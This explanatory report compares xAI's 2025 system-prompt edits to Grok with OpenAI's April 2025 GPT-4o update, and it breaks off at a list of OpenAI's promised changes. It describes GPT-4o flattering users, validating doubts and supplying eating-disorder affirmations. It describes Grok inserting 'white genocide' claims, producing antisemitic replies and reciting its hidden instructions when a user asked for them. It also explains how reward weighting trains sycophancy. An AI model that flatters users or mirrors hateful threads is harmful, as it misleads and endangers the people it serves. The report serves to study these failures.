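# Grok's 2025 system-prompt edits and the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: which remedies fit which failure

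## How instructions and training shape a chatbot's answers

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and video games. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions (Newsday, 2025). Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an update that caused GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to flatter users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and traced the fault to training.

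### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a candle shop. They mention that they sell about $300 of candles a month and that the rent would be $2,000.

A chatbot is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to calculate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. The computer adds that piece and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training sets the weights, and ordinary conversations don't change them. To give the model new information or instructions without retraining it, the company has to put them in text that comes before the answer.

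The system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation to tell the chatbot how to behave. Users don't normally see it, though some companies publish theirs. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt for its Claude chatbots supplies the current date and encourages habits such as a fixed format for computer code. The prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is thousands of words of ordinary English. One line limits Claude to a single question per reply, and another tells it to avoid the word "genuinely".

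Surrounding software then adds to this or removes parts of it. The Grok prompt quoted in *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is a template with code in it. The sentence about web search drops out when search is off, and the sentences about memory appear only when memory is on. The same file can therefore yield several different production prompts, meaning the complete instructions that the live system receives. Anthropic's prompt also lists six kinds of reminder or warning that the company may send during a conversation, for example when an automatic classifier flags a message. Anthropic appends at least one of them to the user's message, so the user message the model receives can include sentences the user never typed.

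The chatbot then receives material fetched for the particular question. A search might return shop rents in the user's town, and a memory feature might add that the user hates their office job. On X, the chatbot also receives earlier posts in the thread. Most of this material is not phrased as an instruction, but it can still steer the answer. In July 2025, xAI explained in a notice reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that Grok 4 had searched the web when users asked for its surname and had picked up a meme in which it was "MechaHitler". The same month, xAI found that an instruction to follow a user's "tone and context" had led Grok to reinforce hate speech from earlier in the thread, according to another notice on Willison's weblog.

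These texts can conflict, and developers try to settle in advance which should take precedence. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a document stating how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction a level of authority, with OpenAI's firmest rules above what developers and users ask for. But the model has to learn this ranking, and it does so imperfectly. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. Even a clearly written instruction from an operator can therefore produce a result nobody expected.

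### Post-training

In its first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but has no consistent way of behaving as an assistant. It develops one in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in this process.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People or existing models write ideal responses to a broad range of requests, and the company adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce answers like them.

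In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt. The company's software scores them using reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI says its signals address questions including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The relative weight the company gives each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

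An example with invented figures shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose the candle question gets two answers, a frank one that points out that the rent is more than six times the sales, and a flattering one that praises the user's courage and tells them to sign the lease. One signal scores accuracy and another scores how much users will like the answer, each from 0 to 1. The frank answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for liking, while the flattering one gets 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for liking.

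| Weight on accuracy / liking | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 30% / 70% | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Training moves the model towards frankness under the first weighting and away from it under the second, even though nobody has written an instruction to flatter and each signal still gives both answers the same scores. Training drift is a change in behaviour that results from training but that nobody specified.

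In one silly case of drift, OpenAI found that some of its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins, especially for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality setting. According to Gizmodo, the company compared reinforcement learning outputs with and without the creature words, and found one reward signal that scored those with the words higher. By then the mentions had spread beyond the Nerdy setting.

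### Sycophancy

The flattering reply about the candle shop is an example of sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The user has supplied figures showing that the plan won't work, and the chatbot congratulates them on it. In a second form of sycophancy, the chatbot gives the frank answer, but when the user replies "I don't think that's right", it apologizes and drops its objection, even though the user has offered no new facts.

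Agreement alone doesn't make an answer sycophantic. If the candles brought in $20,000 a month, encouragement might be good advice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted, given the context. This definition makes sycophancy harder to measure, because a grader first has to judge whether the user was right.

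The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer agreeable answers and training on their preferences teaches the model to agree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if the comparisons favour answers that go along with the user's premise, the reward model can learn a rule of thumb that agreement is good, and that optimizing against that reward can amplify agreement even with false premises.

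People's preference for agreeable answers looks weaker than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three public collections of human choices between answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and ties were the most common result in all three. The preference also seems to depend a good deal on who is judging. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on a public model-ranking site leaned towards the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries leaned slightly against it. None of this is ChatGPT's own feedback data, so it can't establish what happened to GPT-4o. It does suggest that "users like flattery" is too crude, and that a company would have to look at which users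 are giving the ratings and what they are rating.

Some sycophancy begins before post-training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions. When a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, even the base models shifted towards B, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger with a record of being wrong. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of their weakly held correct answers. These were mostly small models answering with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to long conversations about a user's life. Still, they are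 a reason to test separately whether a model defers to a user's stated opinion and whether it gives in to an objection.

Context can increase sycophancy without any change to the model's weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI similarly reported that user memory had in some cases made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

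### Prompt edits and training changes

A company that wants its chatbot to behave differently can rewrite the instructions or retrain the model.

| | Prompt edit | Training change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can make it | One person with access to the live prompt, unless a review rule stops them | People with control of training data, reward signals and computing power |
| How fast it takes effect | As soon as the new text goes live | After a training run and a rollout |
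| Readable trace | A sentence in the prompt | None in the weights; the effect shows in behaviour |
| How to undo it | Delete or reword the sentence | Restore an earlier model or train again |

xAI's account of the Grok incident shows how few hands a prompt edit can need. The statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, puts the change at about 3:15 in the morning and concedes that it circumvented the company's existing code review. A training change passes through more hands. For a ChatGPT update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates the result. That gives colleagues more occasions to object, although it also means that a fault can come from the combination and belong to no single person's change.

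Editing a system prompt changes a chatbot's answers faster than retraining the model. The AI Futures Project says post-training takes weeks or months in many cases, and considers it poorly suited to a chief executive's passing whims. But the Grok edit produced off-topic replies the same day. The GPT-4o episode offers a fairly clean comparison, since OpenAI changed both the system prompt and the deployed model to fix the same fault. Late on a Sunday night, it edited the system prompt to soften the model's behaviour quickly. On the Monday, it began a rollback to an earlier version, which took around 24 hours even though that version needed no new training.

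Someone who opens an edited prompt can point to the sentence and ask who wrote it. A model's weights are billions of numbers, none of which can be read as an instruction to "flatter the user". A training change leaves records inside the company, such as the list of reward signals and the data. Those records show what the developers did, but finding which part caused a given habit may still take an investigation, as it did with the goblins.

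Undoing a prompt edit is about as easy as making one. Rolling back a training update is also quick, but it discards any improvements along with the fault. Correcting the training itself takes longer, and the fix can come too late for a model already in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward signal responsible and filtered creature words out of the training data, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit, which remained in the model's weights.

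Both prompt edits and training can change a chatbot's answers deliberately or by accident. In 2024, Google's Gemini unintentionally drew racially diverse Vikings and Nazi soldiers because its prompt included an instruction to vary gender and ethnicity. AI Futures Project, which mentions this episode in an essay footnote, warns in the same essay that a company with a patient plan to sway public opinion could do so through fine-tuning, and publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

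### The four jobs of a remedy

A remedy is any measure meant to prevent such a failure or limit its damage. It might serve any of four purposes.

- **Preventing** keeps the faulty change from reaching users. A change review, under which nobody can alter the live system without another person's approval, aims at this.
- **Detecting** means finding out that the answers have gone wrong, whether in a test before release or from live monitoring afterwards.
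- **Explaining** means establishing which change caused the fault and how it got through.
- **Reversing** restores acceptable behaviour, by deleting a line of the prompt or by a rollback.

A measure can do one of these jobs but fail at another. Before the GPT-4o launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The testers had vaguely detected a problem, but no rule required OpenAI to stop the release because of it. A test prevents a bad release only if it is launch-blocking, meaning that a failed result stops the launch. A company can also reverse a bad release before it can explain the failure. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o while it was still working out what had gone wrong.

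## What was changed in Grok's instructions in 2025

In February, May and July 2025, Grok gave answers that xAI disowned, and each time the company traced them to text added to the chatbot's instructions. Much of the public information about that text comes from xAI. Users and reporters could see Grok's answers and could sometimes get it to reveal its instructions, but they couldn't see who had made which edits.

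### February: an order to ignore critical sources

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February, and within days it had embarrassed its owner. Users posted screenshots in which it named Musk and Donald Trump as deserving the death penalty. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who ran its engineering, calling this a "really terrible and bad failure". The quick fix, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), was a new line in the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death-penalty cases. So xAI was already dealing with unwelcome answers by editing the prompt.

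On February 23, an X user posting as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of another instruction, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In his post, which MacRumors (2025) reproduced, Walls said the line was in the part of the prompt that handles search results. *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (Jackson, 2025) explains that a user found it simply by asking Grok to print out all the instructions it was following when it answered a question about the biggest spreader of disinformation. The line did not work very well. In an archived conversation described in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025), Grok called Musk "a notable contender" for the title and then disclosed the order to ignore sources.

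Babuschkin confirmed the text, so Grok had not invented it, as chatbots can when a user asks for their instructions. He said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", but would keep their job. He also said that Musk was not involved at any point and that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out.

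Babuschkin also presented the episode as a success for openness. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," he wrote, in a post that Windows Central (2025) quoted. xAI had not yet begun publishing the prompt in February, so this openness meant only that a user might get Grok to recite it. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin answered that the instruction kept the text from appearing in replies by accident.

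Outside evidence supports the reported removal. When Jones's team at Euronews repeated the question, Grok answered "Elon Musk" without hedging. Babuschkin is the only source for who made the edit and why, and xAI had not replied to a request for corroboration when Euronews published. His account also leaves it unclear whether anyone reviewed the change. The employee supposedly asked nobody, yet The Decoder reported that the edit was missed in a review before a larger update went live. Perhaps a reviewer looked at a bundle of changes and overlooked one line, which would be a different weakness from having no reviewer.

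The Decoder found that by April both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had begun calling it difficult to identify the biggest spreader of misinformation, however the reporter phrased the question. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's later article *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that the company might be using other controls, such as fine-tuning. That is an inference from Grok's answers, and nobody outside xAI could check it. When someone called for more transparency about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

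Some later accounts, including heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* and the AI Futures Project's essay, date the February episode to 2024. That can't be right, because the instruction was in Grok 3's prompt.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

xAI said that at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. That day, a baseball podcast asked the bot for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* reproduces the reply, in which Grok gave a figure and then moved on to South African farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users who asked about HBO's name changes or a wrestling match got similar replies, and that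 CNBC could reproduce the behaviour. Newsday reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and also got a reply about South Africa.

Grok hedged many of these replies, and ended the one about Henderson by noting that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. The edit became apparent because Grok kept raising the subject unprompted. When users complained that it was off topic, it apologized and immediately returned to the subject of South Africa.

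Outside researchers had a fair idea of the cause before xAI explained it. Golbeck noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, whereas chatbot output normally varies. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the subject and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but he did not rule out botched fine-tuning, in which the model learns a new pattern too well and applies it everywhere.

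The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on Thursday it posted a statement confirming that the cause was a prompt change that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of company policy. VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no technical detail about the edit or how it had got past the company's review of prompt changes.

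The wording that circulates as the inserted instruction comes from Grok itself. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, shared an exchange in which the chatbot gave its supposedly "verbatim" prompt, and Landymore quotes the passage in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. The passage instructs Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and acknowledge that the issue is complex, but to make sure the perspective comes through "even if the query is unrelated".

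This account fits the replies well, but Grok could have pieced it together from users' posts and news reports, which it cited in at least one conversation as evidence that someone had tampered with it. It also contradicted the account by telling CNBC that no one had programmed it to promote the subject. xAI confirmed in May that there had been an edit but never released its wording, whereas in February an xAI engineer had vouched for the text that users extracted.

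Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought the quoted instruction was probably not genuine. He proposed that the political instruction had been given to a separate model, which searched X and the web before Grok replied and passed Grok its results as a "Post Analysis". Grok had mentioned such an analysis in several replies. Grok's own system prompt would then have contained nothing about South Africa. xAI later said the edit was made to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X". If xAI's statement is accurate, it is evidence against Fraser's theory, though the phrase could refer to more than one piece of text.

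On May 15, Grok also questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI blamed the same unauthorized edit. But the prompt xAI published that Thursday told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Grok's doubt of historians may therefore have come partly from text xAI had approved.

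### Who made the May edit

xAI named nobody. Its statement says only that "an unauthorized modification was made". Many news reports, including Newsday's, attributed the edit to an employee, and xAI encouraged that reading by promising that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. The phrase "rogue employee" isn't in the statement. Grok used it in a joking reply to a user, which VentureBeat quoted.

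Many observers doubted that a subordinate had acted alone. AI Futures Project described a sceptical public asking why one company had so many rogue-employee incidents, and pointed to its "politics-obsessed white South African owner". Musk often posted claims about the persecution of white South Africans, and posted several more the day after the incident.

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* adds a possible trigger. The day before the edit, Musk had shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road, posted by an account that claimed each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true. Hours before someone changed its instructions, Grok publicly contradicted Musk by replying that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race.

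Gizmodo also pointed out that 3:15 a.m. in California, when the edit was made, was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land. This shows only that he could easily have been awake. The article makes a better point about his record. In 2023, Platformer reported that Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters to demand changes to its algorithm after a Super Bowl post by President Biden drew more views than his own.

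This evidence concerns motive and habit. Gizmodo concedes that it has no proof Musk was involved, and suggests that staff may instead have seen Grok correcting him and tilted it in his favour unasked. The fact that the edit bypassed review doesn't clearly show whether he was involved. As the owner, he could have ordered a new prompt without evading his own reviewers, but an order to change it at once might also have bypassed them. There is good evidence that someone edited the prompt outside the normal process, but it doesn't identify the person.

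### The three measures xAI promised

The same statement announced three changes:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A monitoring team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

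xAI put prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot on X in a public repository called grok-prompts, though how closely these files match what the live bot receives is a separate question. Neowin (2025) described the release as the first time a frontier AI company had made such prompts public. That is wrong. Anthropic had been publishing Claude's system prompts since August 2024. A contemporary report, TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, listed Anthropic beside xAI as one of the few major companies that did so. The archive has since grown long enough that Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, could turn it into a browsable record of dated changes.

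xAI was vaguer about the other two promises. Since it hadn't explained how someone got round the old review, outsiders had no way of telling whether the new checks would close the gap.

### July: old instructions return

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". By the following Tuesday, the bot was calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR described a thread in which Grok accused an X user of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods and wrote "every damn time" about the account's surname, Steinberg. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

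Two changes had reached Grok's instructions in the preceding days. One was an edit to the published prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, dates it to the July 4 weekend, while Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI dated it to Monday, July 7, in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The other was a change to code upstream of the bot, in the software that prepares the material Grok receives. This change added a block of deprecated instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use. xAI disclosed it in an apology late on Friday, July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

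| | Edit to the published prompt | Upstream code change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took effect | Between July 5 and July 7 | About 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 |
| Main wording | Don't shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated; assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Tell it like it is and don't fear offending the politically correct; reflect the tone of the post; reply like a human |
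| How it ended | xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on July 8 | xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM on July 8, after 16 hours, and later deleted the instructions |
| Blamed in the apology | No | Yes |

xAI deliberately edited the published prompt, but said the old instructions had returned unintentionally. Willison found that the line about offending people was not in the history of xAI's published prompts.

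xAI used ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what changes, to find out which of the old instructions had caused the hateful replies. The code had added eleven instructions. An engineer can remove one of them and rerun a thread that drew a hateful reply. If the new reply is acceptable, the removed instruction helped cause the fault. Testing instructions one at a time isn't always enough, because if either of two instructions would produce the fault by itself, removing only one changes nothing. xAI said that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments", but it didn't report how many threads it tried or how often each version went wrong.

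xAI blamed three of Grok's instructions. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating information already in the post.

These instructions could combine when an account posts something hateful about Jews and tags Grok. Grok is instructed to reflect the post's contemptuous tone without repeating its content, so it has to add something new in the same spirit and make it engaging. The line about political correctness removes a reason to hold back. xAI concluded that Grok had put engaging the user and fitting in with earlier posts above its "core values". Musk made a similar point on July 9, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

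Mirroring explains the goaded replies better than it explains some of the others. Engadget noted that Grok sometimes brought up the Nazis without any prompting. MS NOW's opinion piece *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the weekend, before the code change. A user asked what might ruin films for some viewers, and Grok's answer included "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". The user then asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok named Jewish executives. NBC News reported that Grok had earlier criticized the myth of Jewish control of Hollywood.

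Grok's first answer in that thread didn't repeat anything in the question, and the old instructions weren't yet live. The edit to the published prompt seems the more likely cause, although MS NOW cautions that Grok's answers vary too much for anyone to attribute a single one to a particular cue. xAI's apology therefore explains the worst 16 hours but not the days before them, and it doesn't mention the "politically incorrect" line that xAI had removed that Tuesday.

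xAI had said that the root cause was independent of the underlying language model, but the day after the apology, Musk gave another explanation. He wrote, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread can set off antisemitic replies only in a model that has learned to write them. Patrick Hall told NPR that he wasn't surprised by the results, given that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data.

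In its apology, xAI described the standard tests it runs before any change to the bot. Staff evaluate a new model by itself, then connect it to the bot and test the whole system for truthfulness and behaviour. They also red-team the bot by trying to provoke bad answers, and test its prompt and tools against the range of personas found on X. xAI didn't say whether the July 7 code change had gone through all these tests. Either the tests missed a fault that X users exposed within a day, or the procedure allowed a code change that nobody regarded as a prompt edit to alter Grok's instructions without full testing.

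Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, alleges in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 that the company fired him for raising concerns about how much weight it gave to safety in general (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, in Ukrainian). According to the complaint, Kim worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the Hitler posts. These are one side's claims in a dismissal dispute, and they don't settle what xAI tested on July 7.

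After deleting the old instructions, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's failures and tested the whole system again. It also said that it had added monitoring tools and pre-release processes, which it did not describe, and that it would publish Grok's new prompt on GitHub.

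## How the April 2025 GPT-4o update became sycophantic

xAI traced Grok's failures to lines of text, but OpenAI had to look for its fault in the way it had trained a model. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe one who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Their article is a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

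*The User Is Always… a Genius!* collects other examples. One user invented a story about saving a toaster from a runaway trolley, which killed three cows and two cats instead, and ChatGPT reassured them that they had prioritized what mattered most to them. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

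### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and explained in one sentence that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on May 2, was much more detailed.

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o included better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI said that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy".

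In one of the changes, OpenAI began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal in training. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

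OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and published it a week after the release. Neither post explains what the primary reward measured or how much weight each signal had. Neither describes retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have been the most direct way to find out what each contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That supports the explanation, but it also comes from inside the company.

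It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data this way for the first time, since it had been collecting the data for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models. Perhaps the company had used them before in some other form and first made them a separate reward in this update.

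### How a new reward can tip the balance

As with the candle-shop answers, giving one signal more weight can reverse which answer training favours. Another set of invented figures shows where the balance tips. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of w and the primary reward has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

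- Honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- Flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher overall when 0.5 + 0.4w is greater than 0.8 − 0.4w, that is, when w is above 0.375. So with feedback weighted at 40%, the flattering answer scores higher even though the primary reward is higher for the honest one and has 60% of the weight.

The threshold depends on how strongly each signal prefers its favourite. The primary reward prefers honesty by 0.3 and users prefer flattery by 0.5, so the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5). If users come to like flattery more, it falls. Suppose a better memory lets ChatGPT make its compliments more personal, and users' score for the flattering answer rises from 0.9 to 1.0. The threshold is then 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.333. Two changes can now each pass a separate test and still fail together:

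| Version of the model | Weight on feedback | Users' score for flattery | Honest total | Flattering total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.720 | 0.580 |
| More weight on feedback only | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.660 | 0.640 |
| Better memory only | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.720 | 0.600 |
| Both changes | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.660 | 0.675 |

The example shows only that OpenAI's account is arithmetically possible and that testing each ingredient separately wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI hasn't said that memory worked this way.

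The flattering answer's reward is only 0.015 higher in the last row, but a small difference can change a model a great deal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses a standard idealized formula for this kind of training. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favors higher rewards. Suppose the original model flattered 10% of the time and β is 100. If only the weight on feedback increases, the honest answer leads by 0.02 and training cuts flattery to about 1.5%. With both changes, flattery rises to about 33%. Real training only approximates the formula, but this is one reason a developer can't assume that a slight adjustment to the rewards will have a slight effect on users.

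### The decision to launch

OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally produced good results, including on behaviour. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users trying to do harm and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

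The company then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test. The Times reported that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful for the test, and that the standout was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

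The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. OpenAI measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, but it had trained the model partly to earn good thumbs ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, that preference pushes the model towards flattery in training and then improves its test results.

The only warning came from people who tried the model. OpenAI has experts talk to each new model before launch, in what it informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team found the new model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top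 language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

If the Times's sources are right, OpenAI had a more precise warning than its post suggests. Altman also seems to have known that the model tended to flatter. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on April 26 that he had admitted it still "glazes too much" (slang for excessive praise) and had promised a fix.

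OpenAI's managers had to weigh good metrics against the misgivings of a few experts. They launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". OpenAI also admitted that its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company hadn't built a test to check whether the model complied.

### The rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
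| --- | --- |
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as expected |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | Edited the system prompt to soften the behaviour |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours |
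| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished the rollback for free users, with paying users to follow that day, and published its first explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | Published its second explanation |

Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name GG, an update from late March 2025. Their account fits better with OpenAI's statement that it went back to the "previous" version.

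GG, the version OpenAI restored, was itself sycophantic. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and the Times counts GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. So although OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, the rollback probably reduced the sycophancy without removing it. The new reward signal introduced in the April update, HH, may explain the increase in sycophancy from GG to HH, but GG must have become sycophantic for some other reason.

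Some accounts wrongly describe the original update as a change to the system prompt. Glitchwire states that OpenAI updated GPT-4o's system message on April 25, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* more cautiously mentions a prompt change that "may have caused this". The confusion began with OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who announced the Sunday-night patch by writing that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

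Willison (2025) then compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the patch, and at first blamed the old prompt. He later corrected this because OpenAI had confirmed that the suspicious line, which told the model to match the user's "vibe", wasn't responsible, and other observers said the line had been there for much longer. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin suggested that once a company has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights and prompting can't easily remove it, which would make the prompt edit only a stopgap.

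### What OpenAI promised to change

Across the two posts, OpenAI promised to:

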